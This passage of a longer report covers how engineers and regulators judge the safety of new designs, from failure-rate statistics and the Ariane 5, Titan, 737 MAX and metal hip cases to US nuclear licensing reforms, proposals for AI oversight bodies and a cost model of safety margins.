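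Software can be very reliable. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that tests alone can't establish such reliability in advance, so they suggest designing the rest of the system not to depend on it. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, designers can never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

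### Adding prior evidence

An engineer usually knows something about a system before testing it, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 failure-free hours should give even odds that the system will run for another 1,000 without failing. To be much more confident than that, the engineer needs strong prior beliefs, and it is easy to choose ones that give the desired answer.

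Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to prevent this. The assessor states only a limited belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some level. They then calculate with the most pessimistic assumptions that fit that belief.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/*n* rule, a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to support the claim that it is at least as safe. Now suppose that the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that. The pessimistic assumption is that otherwise the car is just slightly worse than a human driver, since such a car is the hardest to tell from a safe one. The calculation then goes as follows:

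1. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1.
2. A car at the human rate has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality. A car that is a hundred times safer has a 99% chance.
3. The second chance is 2.1 times the first, so 69 million miles are enough.

An assessor who is only 10% confident at the start would need 476 million miles, considerably more than the 3/*n* rule demands.

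This answers the claim that testing can't establish low failure rates, but the answer depends heavily on the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify separately, and on how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much experience is needed. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* past projects and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes. Each of those projects must have been similar to the new one, and long use must have confirmed its success. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

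The method also limits how safe a car can be shown to be. If the assessor's prior belief is only about whether the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, no amount of driving can support a claim that it is safer than that.

### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. It reused Ariane 4's inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's position and movement, and the system's software, but the two rockets were not similar enough for this to be safe. Ariane 4 flew 116 times between 1988 and 2003, and according to Schäbe and Braband, none of its three failures came from this system.

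Part of the software aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for a while after lift-off so that engineers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 had no use for it after lift-off, but the builders left it in. During flight, this software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that could not hold a value above 32,767. The programmers had protected four similar variables against such errors. They left three unprotected, including this one, to limit the load on the processor and because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large margin.

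That was true of Ariane 4. Ariane 5 followed a different path and built up horizontal speed much faster, so about 37 seconds into the flight the number became too large and the computer shut down. The backup computer, running the same software, had just shut down for the same reason. The failed unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main flight computer treated as flight data, so it swung the engine nozzles hard to correct a deviation that did not exist. The rocket turned sharply, broke up and destroyed itself.

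More flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the fault, because none of them would have followed Ariane 5's path, which took the software outside its operating envelope. Even 116 flights without a failure of the component would give an upper bound of only about 2.6% on the chance of failure per flight. A million would have given a much lower bound, but it still would not have applied to Ariane 5. Schäbe and Braband report that the project reduced testing because of the good record. The official inquiry, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that a ground test with Ariane 5's simulated flight path could have exposed the problem.

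### The Titan submersible

The design of the submersible *Titan* had very little track record. On 18 June 2023 the vessel imploded on the way down to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people on board. Its operator, OceanGate, had made the main part of the hull from carbon fibre, whereas passenger vessels for such depths normally have metal hulls. Engineers had little experience of how carbon fibre behaves under repeated deep-sea pressure. OceanGate had already replaced an earlier carbon-fibre hull after it cracked.

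Owners of passenger submersibles usually have an independent classification society check the design, construction and upkeep against published rules. OceanGate did not, and argued in 2019 that classification was too slow for innovative designs and did nothing about operator error, which it blamed for most accidents. The first point has some merit, since rules based on metal hulls may not suit a new material. But an outside review of the tests is then more useful, because the designer has no established rule to check the work against.

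OceanGate relied partly on acoustic sensors and strain gauges to warn of damage to *Titan*'s hull. As *Titan* surfaced from a dive in July 2022, the people on board heard a loud bang, and the strain readings changed on later dives. The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation concluded in its August 2025 report that OceanGate should have analysed these data and acted on them during the 2022 expedition. The company took no action, did no preventive maintenance and stored the vessel poorly over the winter. The board called the disaster preventable and named inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection as primary causes.

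*Titan* had reached the wreck about a dozen times before. Even if those dives had been identical, independent trials, a dozen successes would only have put an upper bound of roughly one in five on the chance of failure per dive. But the hull was getting weaker, so an engineer who only counted successful dives would have become more confident as the danger grew. The strain readings were better evidence than the number of successful dives.

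### Designs that change every few months

Developers often replace software before it can build up a long record. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that test results supporting a reliability claim must come from the same version of the software, so a strict assessor restarts the count with each new version. If a version stays in service for three months, one unit running day and night logs about 2,190 hours, which gives a bound of one failure per 730 hours. A thousand units give a bound of one per 730,000 hours. That is useful for failures that users can occasionally tolerate, but it is more than a thousand times too weak for the aviation target.

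Starting from zero wastes evidence if the change was small. Some regulators accept a product partly because it is at least as safe as an earlier one, and Zhao and colleagues calculated what such a claim is worth. Suppose the old version of a self-driving car has completed its 69 million miles without a fatality:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed without a fatality |
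|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed. The assessor had direct reasons to be 90% confident that the old version was very safe, but is only 80% confident that the new one is no worse, and the old version's miles can't remove the remaining doubt.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study the milder case of an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. They leave changes to the car's software for future work.

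Confidence of 99% is hard to justify when developers have retrained a system or rewritten much of it. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where even an ordinary bug fix is as likely to make the software worse as better. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping the safety functions in a separate, simple part that doesn't change with the rest. That part can build up a record across many versions, although a new version may place demands on it that earlier ones didn't, as Ariane 5 did with its inherited software.

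Developers can also limit how much they need to prove at any one time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new type of aircraft. A thousand test flights may not show that the type will be safe for its whole life, but together with evidence from its development, they may justify six months of service with a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they support the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for self-driving cars that combines staged release with conservative Bayesian inference. The approach works best if the design stays largely the same between stages. If each stage brings a new version, evidence from earlier stages supports the new version only as far as the developer can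 show that it is no worse than the previous one.

A design that changes every few months can be proven only in a limited sense. A developer can show that a particular version fails less often than some moderate rate under stated conditions, and can often show more about the parts that have not changed. A few months of successful use cannot show that a catastrophic failure is as rare as aviation requires. That assurance has to come from analysis, independent safeguards, or limits on the damage a failure could do.

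## How have regulators treated new designs?

Regulators approve new designs in three main ways. They check a design against a detailed rule, they ask the designer to show that it reaches a required level of performance, or they accept it because it closely resembles one they have already approved. Many regulators combine all three.

A detailed rule specifies what to build, such as a lift rope at least 8 millimetres thick. The designer knows in advance what will pass, and the inspector needs little judgement. But the people who wrote the rule had existing designs in mind, so a new design may fail inspection for a reason unrelated to safety, or pass because nobody has yet written a rule about the danger it poses.

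A performance requirement specifies a result, such as a maximum failure rate, and leaves the method to the designer. This is fairer to new designs, but the designer has to produce the evidence and the regulator needs experts who can judge it. Tests alone can't confirm very low failure rates, so both sides depend on calculations for those.

The cheapest way to get a new product approved is usually to show that it resembles an approved one, concentrating on the differences between them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a similar allowance for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model. Relying on similarity works badly if the older product was unsafe, or if the differences matter more than they seem to.

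### How aviation approves a new aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, which confirms that a design meets the airworthiness rules. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it as follows:

1. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA settles which rules the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the date of the application.
2. The two sides agree how the manufacturer will show compliance with each rule, by analysis, ground tests or flight tests.
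3. The manufacturer does the work and the FAA reviews it. The FAA delegates much of the reviewing to employees of the manufacturer, whom it authorises to act on its behalf.
4. The FAA issues the certificate. The factory needs a separate approval, and so does each finished aircraft.

When a design has a novel feature that the rules don't adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions meant to provide the same level of safety as the existing rules. It wrote them in 2007 for the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. Boeing calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed within ten days, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two such failures so early would have been at most about 1 in 20,000. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)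 found that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell, and that the FAA had not noticed the omission.

Manufacturers can also change an approved aircraft and apply for an amended certificate. In principle, the changed aircraft must meet the latest rules, but the FAA allows exceptions for changes that are not significant, for parts the change doesn't affect, and where meeting a newer rule would be impractical or add little safety. A change counts as significant if, for example, the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold. A good argument for these exceptions is that the unchanged parts have a record of use, and that manufacturers might leave old aircraft unimproved if every improvement meant meeting all the latest rules.

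### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In 2011 Boeing launched the MAX, a fourth generation with larger, more efficient engines, to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to be able to switch to it without expensive simulator training. The FAA approved the first model in March 2017 under an amended certificate and excused it from some newer rules, including one on crew alerts.

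The new engines sat further forward and higher, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), Boeing employees worried in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification and training work. They decided to describe it as an addition to the 737's existing speed trim system.

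The first version of MCAS activated only at high speed, when both the g-force and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) were high, and it could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. MCAS now depended on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two, and it could activate repeatedly. Boeing's safety analysis did not rate an unwanted activation in normal flight as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who set the training requirements didn't know about the stronger version.

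On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than twenty times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the motor that moves the tail. It also estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing revised the software. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure occurred on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The pilots switched off the motor, could not move the tail by hand at high speed, and switched the motor back on. All 157 people on board died. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020.

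Indonesian investigators blamed Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the dependence on one sensor and the missing information, along with maintenance and crew errors. The NTSB found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react when a failed sensor set off several alarms at once. An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA had never evaluated MCAS as a complete function, because Boeing's documents described it in fragments. The panel recommended that reviewers look at how a change affects the whole aircraft. The House committee also blamed commercial pressure, concealment by Boeing and weak oversight of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

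MCAS now compares readings from both sensors, activates once per event and cannot overpower the pilot's controls. All MAX pilots must train for it in a simulator. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. It also gave the FAA more control over delegated work, especially on novel features.

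Many critics concluded that the FAA should have treated the MAX as a new aircraft. A committee that advised the US transportation secretary disagreed in January 2020, finding that a new certificate would not necessarily have made it safer. The 787 is evidence for the committee's view, since it was fully certified as a new type despite a wrong assumption about its batteries. A new certificate would have required the MAX to meet the rule on crew alerts, but reviewers could still have accepted the same four-second assumption.

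### Medical devices and metal-on-metal hips

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has two main routes for medical devices. For premarket approval, the manufacturer must provide scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. For the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

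Most 510(k) applications contain no clinical trial. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing an application for premarket approval and 20 hours on a 510(k).

A predicate may itself have reached the market through an earlier predicate, and the chain can become very long. In 2005 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the hip's chain of predicates through 95 devices and more than five decades, back to metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed.

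The ASR XL's shallow cup tended to wear at the edge and release cobalt and chromium into the body. DePuy recalled the ASR XL and a related hip-resurfacing device in August 2010, after a British registry found that about 13% of ASR XL patients needed another operation within five years. Surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of the two devices worldwide. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the FDA had refused to approve the resurfacing device, which used a similar cup but needed full premarket approval. Since 2016 the FDA has required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements as well.

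Small increases in failure rate can add up even if every comparison is done honestly. Suppose each device in a chain fails 5% more often than its predecessor, a difference too small for most trials to detect. After 20 steps, the failure rate is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, times the original. A regulator can prevent this by comparing each new device with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor.

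In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) process generally can't show that a device is safe and effective, and recommended replacing it, though it did not claim that many of the devices on sale were unsafe. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) found that 71% of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009 involved devices cleared through 510(k). But 510(k) applications are also far more common. Between 2003 and 2007 the FDA reviewed more than 13,000 of them and only 217 original applications for premarket approval. Ralph Hall, a law professor who defended the 510(k) process, calculated that more than 99% of cleared devices had no serious safety recall. This is partly because the riskiest devices usually go through premarket approval instead.

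Defenders also argue that small improvements would reach patients much later if each one needed a clinical trial. Even premarket approval doesn't require a trial for every change. In 2004 the FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart, without a new trial, as a modification of an approved product. Doctors had implanted about 268,000 by 2007, when Medtronic withdrew the wire because too many were breaking.

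### Reactor rules written for water

Nuclear regulators require plants to withstand a list of design-basis accidents without a dangerous release of radiation. For a conventional reactor, one such accident is a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, combined with a loss of outside power and the failure of one piece of safety equipment. Under US rules, the emergency cooling must still keep the metal tubes around the fuel below about 1,200°C. The list can omit an accident or understate its severity. The Fukushima plant in Japan was built for a tsunami of less than 6 metres, but the one that struck in 2011 was about 14 metres high.

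US nuclear plants use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, mostly under high pressure. A reactor cooled by liquid sodium runs at close to atmospheric pressure, so its coolant would not suddenly boil if a pipe broke. Its designer may still have to work through requirements for high-pressure water and ask for exemptions. Sodium also burns in air, a danger that rules about water don't address. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Ashley Finan of the Clean Air Task Force explained the problem to the Senate in 2016, comparing it to judging electric cars by the specifications for catalytic converters.

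Regulators have also been too lenient with new reactors. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, allowed construction of Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit. Longstreth and colleagues report that the commission's own safety advisers had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. Two of the 103 fuel assemblies later melted, though no radiation escaped. In 1974 Congress split the commission and made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for safety.

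In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, licensing rules for any type of reactor. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, performance-based alternative to the older rules. Applicants propose their own measures of risk and show that the design meets them, largely through probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often different chains of failures would lead to an accident. These estimates are hardest to check for new reactors, which have the least failure data. Decades earlier, US government auditors had warned the NRC not to base decisions solely or mainly on such estimates.

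The need for new rules for new designs is less clear than the car analogy suggests. A 2018 Massachusetts Institute of Technology report predicted that writing them would take years and probably not speed up licensing. *The Urgency of NRC Reform* (Greenwald, 2026) reports that TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, got its construction permit under the existing rules in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. But TerraPower used a method of choosing design-basis accidents that is also part of the new rules, Part 53, according to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

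### The US reforms since May 2025

On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to decide on each application for a new reactor within 18 months. He said in the order that the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978, but that only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. He accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the risks of other energy sources.

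In March 2026 the NRC said it would meet the 23 November deadline, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, the NRC had scheduled several of the most important rules for after that date. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the rule for very small reactors for January 2027, and the rules for radiation protection and general reactor licensing for February.

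The NRC completed some major changes in the autumn. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that a new rule sets strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings, under which even the most complex cases should finish in about 11 to 13.5 months. Another rule, published in November, limits the NRC's committee of outside safety experts mainly to "novel or noteworthy" issues. It takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, favours focusing the committee on new safety questions, since it has also spent time on familiar designs.

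In October the NRC also approved a rule that lets companies that have tested a reactor under the Energy or Defense Department use the results when they apply for a commercial licence. They must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared this would weaken independent review. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently.

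Another of the May 2025 orders set a goal of three test reactors reaching criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts four by that date and seven new designs by late November. These were physics tests, so they provide little evidence about how a reactor behaves after months at full power. One company has already dismantled its reactor to make way for the next.

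The most direct change to a safety margin concerns radiation. The NRC limits the public's exposure from the facilities it regulates to 100 millirem a year, about ten times the dose from a chest X-ray. For about fifty years, it has also required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below its limits, but it now proposes to replace this requirement with added precautions as doses approach the limits. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, who says the change only removes ambiguity, and a consultant who calls the old principle a "moving target". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases. The NRC expects doses to stay low, partly because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive, though that incentive protects workers more obviously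 than it protects people living nearby.

Supporters of the reforms see delay itself as harmful. Greenwald argues that the public has an interest in efficient licensing because it needs secure energy and lower emissions, but she also wants the NRC to remain independent. Longstreth and colleagues prefer narrow reforms. They warn that restructuring can slow an agency while everyone learns the new system, and that losing public trust could hurt the industry. Guerra and Khlaaf go further, arguing in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that the drive to power AI is undermining nuclear regulation.

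Staffing may matter as much as the rules, because performance-based licensing depends on reviewers who can find the weak point in an unfamiliar argument. NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that "interns and fellows" would replace them, according to FedScoop.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Misleading instruments led the operators to reduce the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. Utilities realised that an accident at one plant could destroy public support for every plant. In December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards across the industry.

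INPO has about 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. It monitors plants' operating data continuously and regularly sends in a team that includes experts from other utilities. The team watches people work for about two weeks, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice and discusses problems with managers. INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating, which the heads of other utilities also hear. Nieh calls this process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

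INPO can't fine a company or close a plant, but a poor INPO rating can raise a plant's insurance premium, and the NRC can act if peer pressure fails. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a severe letter to the utility's board, and the company's top two executives soon left.

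US reactors ran a little over 60% of the time in the 1980s and more than 90% by the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, though stricter NRC oversight and better management also contributed. Peer review can still miss serious problems. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining.

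Camacho reports that in April 2026, only one of the nine new reactor companies in the Energy Department's test programme belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some companies said it was too early to commit, or that INPO's methods would need adapting to small reactors.

The table compares the precedents.

| Route | Who must prove what | Main evidence | Known way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
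| New aircraft type | The manufacturer shows that the design meets all applicable rules | Analysis, ground tests and flight tests | Reviewers accept a wrong assumption, as with the 787's batteries |
| Changed aircraft | The manufacturer shows that the changed and affected parts meet the rules | Tests of those parts, and the record of the rest | Reviewers miss how a change affects the whole aircraft, as with MCAS |
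| 510(k) | The manufacturer shows that the device is equivalent to an older one | Comparison with the predicate, often with laboratory tests | Small differences add up, or the older device was unsafe |
| Premarket approval | The manufacturer shows that the device is safe and effective | Usually clinical trials | Later versions reach patients without a new trial, as with Sprint Fidelis |
| Light-water reactor rules | The applicant shows that the plant survives the listed accidents | Conservative calculations and tests | The list omits or underestimates an accident, and the rules fit other reactors badly |
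| Part 53 | The applicant shows that the risk is low enough | Probabilistic risk assessment, backed by tests | Too new to have a record, but estimates may rest on little data |
| INPO peer review | The plant satisfies experts from its own industry | Operating data and site visits | Companies can stay out, and reviewers can miss a fault, as at Davis-Besse |

### Proposals to copy these institutions for AI

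In a September 2026 Los Angeles Times article, David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, proposed a version of INPO for AI. He argues that regulation has two functions, learning about new risks and punishing companies that break binding rules, and that INPO succeeded by concentrating on the first. He would start with the few large companies working in the United States and expand later. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Victor sees this as similar to INPO's work but not independent enough.

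Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters, makes a similar proposal in the Live Science article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Companies would evaluate each other's frontier models before release, share safety information, agree on limits for certain abilities and let independent auditors check compliance. He also mentions Elon Musk's suggestion of peer review before release, and a plan by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body modelled on the one that oversees US stockbrokers.

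Bhardwaj acknowledges that such a body could become a cartel that slows down rivals, or a public relations exercise that keeps binding rules away. He thinks it can work only with transparency, verification and a government behind it. INPO's history supports this view, since the changes at Peach Bottom came after the NRC closed the plant. The utilities that founded INPO also mostly served separate regions, so they had little to lose by sharing their practices. AI companies compete for the same customers, and Victor expects few of them to lend out key employees or risk their trade secrets. He suggests hiring independent engineers instead. The reluctance of the reactor startups also suggests that a voluntary body that covers the whole industry today may not cover companies that enter later.

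Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said in September 2026 that AI may eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. An international body could agree on common rules, and national regulators would enforce them. Hassan Shahidi of the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation particularly recommends aviation's practice of investigating accidents to prevent the next one rather than to assign blame. Alan Tan, an aviation law expert, objects that everyone agrees that aircraft safety must be rigorous, but there is little agreement on how far AI developers should put safety first. He thinks the United States and China would have to take the lead.

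An international system depends on the quality of its national regulators. Before the 737 MAX crashes, most countries largely relied on the FAA's approval. Afterwards, the European regulator did its own review and cleared the aircraft to return to service in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

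## What does safety cost, and who pays for it?

A company that builds in a safety margin or tests a new design for years pays the initial costs itself. Much of the cost then passes to other people, and some of it never appears in any company's accounts.

| Cost | Example | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | Thicker steel, more tests, more inspectors | The manufacturer, and customers through higher prices |
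| Lost performance | A heavier aircraft carries less cargo | The airline and its customers |
| Delay | A finished product waits for approval | Investors, and users who have to wait |
| Benefits forgone | A patient can't get a drug that would have helped | Users |
| Safer designs never built | A company keeps selling an old design because approval for a better one costs too much | Future users |

Victims of an accident lose their lives, health or property, the company pays compensation and loses sales, and its competitors may suffer as well. The United States began a long break in nuclear construction after the Three Mile Island accident, although only one plant had failed. Safety spending is certain and comes first, but the accident may never happen, or may hurt people who had no say in the spending.

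### A model of the best margin

A simple model weighs the two kinds of cost against each other. Suppose that each unit of margin costs *c*. Without any margin, an accident has probability *p* and causes a loss *L*. Each extra unit of margin reduces the probability by the same proportion, and *k* describes how strongly. With *m* units of margin:

total cost = *c*·*m* + *p*·*L*·e^(−*k*·*m*)

The first term is the spending on safety, which rises steadily. The second is the expected loss from accidents, which falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The total is lowest where a little more margin costs exactly as much as it saves:

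*c* = *k*·*p*·*L*·e^(−*k*·*m*), which gives *m* = ln(*k*·*p*·*L*/*c*)/*k*

As an illustration, suppose *p* is 10%, *L* is $1 billion, *k* is 2 and *c* is $10 million. Then *k*·*p*·*L*/*c* is 20, its logarithm is about 3, and the best margin is about 1.5 units. This reduces the chance of an accident from 10% to 0.5%. The margin costs $15 million and leaves an expected loss of $5 million, for a total of $20 million, compared with $100 million without a margin. Halving the remaining risk would cost another $3.5 million and save only $2.5 million.

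This assumes that whoever chooses the margin bears the whole loss. But a company can go bankrupt, victims may be unable to prove what harmed them, and the law may limit what the company owes. The table shows the margin a company would choose if it minimised only its own costs.

| Share of the loss the company bears | Margin it chooses | Chance of an accident | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
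| All | 1.5 units | 0.5% | $20 million |
| Half | 1.15 units | 1% | $21.5 million |
| A tenth | 0.35 units | 5% | $53.5 million |
| A twentieth | None | 10% | $100 million |

A company that bears a tenth of the loss saves about $11.5 million on its safety margin and adds about $40 million to other people's expected losses.

The model also supports erring towards safety, because a margin that is one unit too small raises the total cost by about $22 million, while one that is a unit too large raises it by about $6 million. If the price of a unit of margin halves, the best level of remaining risk also halves.

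For a new technology, nobody knows *p*, *L* or *k* with any accuracy, and money is a poor measure of a very large loss of life. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing how the best margin changes with circumstances than for calculating that margin.

### The British test of gross disproportion

British law tilts this balance towards safety. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard specialists usually call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case in which the Court of Appeal considered whether the Board should have secured the roof and sides of a mine road. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, quotes the judgment. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to prevent it, and may leave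 out a measure only if there is "a gross disproportion between them".

Suppose a safety measure costs £2 million and would prevent £1 million of expected harm. It fails a plain cost-benefit test, but under the British test the company must still adopt it unless a 2 to 1 ratio of cost to benefit is grossly disproportionate. According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, the threshold for gross disproportion starts just above 1 and rises with the risk, so a company must accept a higher ratio to prevent a possible disaster than to prevent a minor injury.

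In the illustrative model, a company that had to keep adding margin until the cost of adding more reached three times the benefit would choose about 2 units of margin instead of 1.5. The chance of an accident would fall from 0.5% to 0.17%, and the total cost would rise by about $2 million. That is a modest price for protection against an overly optimistic estimate. The rule would also help people who bear the risk but don't share in the savings.

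HSE also doesn't let companies use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against established good practice unless they can demonstrate "unequivocally" that their alternative, such as a cheaper safeguard, is at least as effective.

The test's main weakness is that it is vague. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on what it requires. The trade magazine SHP adds that Edwards was a personal injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the 1974 law that now governs workplace health and safety. A company can't be sure in advance whether a court would consider a ratio of 3 or 5 gross.

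### Why nuclear plants became so expensive

Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that safety rules made too expensive. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, tested this explanation with five decades of US data. They first compared the construction costs of 107 plants. Planners commonly assume that reactors get 1% to 10% cheaper each time the total capacity built doubles. In the United States, costs more than doubled instead. Costs also rose within each of the four most common standard designs, and in three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. The added complexity of newer designs therefore can't be the only cause.

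The researchers then divided the cost of one type of plant into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. In 1988, the government database that supplied the figures listed several causes. Safety rules had multiplied, engineers kept changing designs during construction to meet them, and workers had to redo finished work. The database also listed inflexible quality checks and low morale, but gave no estimate of how much each cause had contributed.

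To get such an estimate, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. The building's cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting work, and the rest to design changes and other causes of falling productivity. In interviews from the period, skilled workers said they got nothing done during 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management. Tools and materials were missing, work areas were overcrowded, and different crews had to be in the same place at the same time.

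The 30% figure probably understates the effect of safety on this building's cost, because some of the design changes were also meant to make the reactor safer. In the later design, natural air flow helps cool the reactor in an emergency without action by the operators, but this required a steel shell five times as thick. The figure also can't be applied to a whole plant, because the direct cost of the containment building was only 3–4% of the total.

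The study measured what the plants cost and did not estimate how many accidents the extra spending prevented, so it can't show that the safety standards were too strict. It does suggest that regulators and companies introduced them wastefully. Meeting a requirement is much cheaper when engineers know about it before construction begins than when workers have to tear out finished concrete.

### What drug approval costs patients

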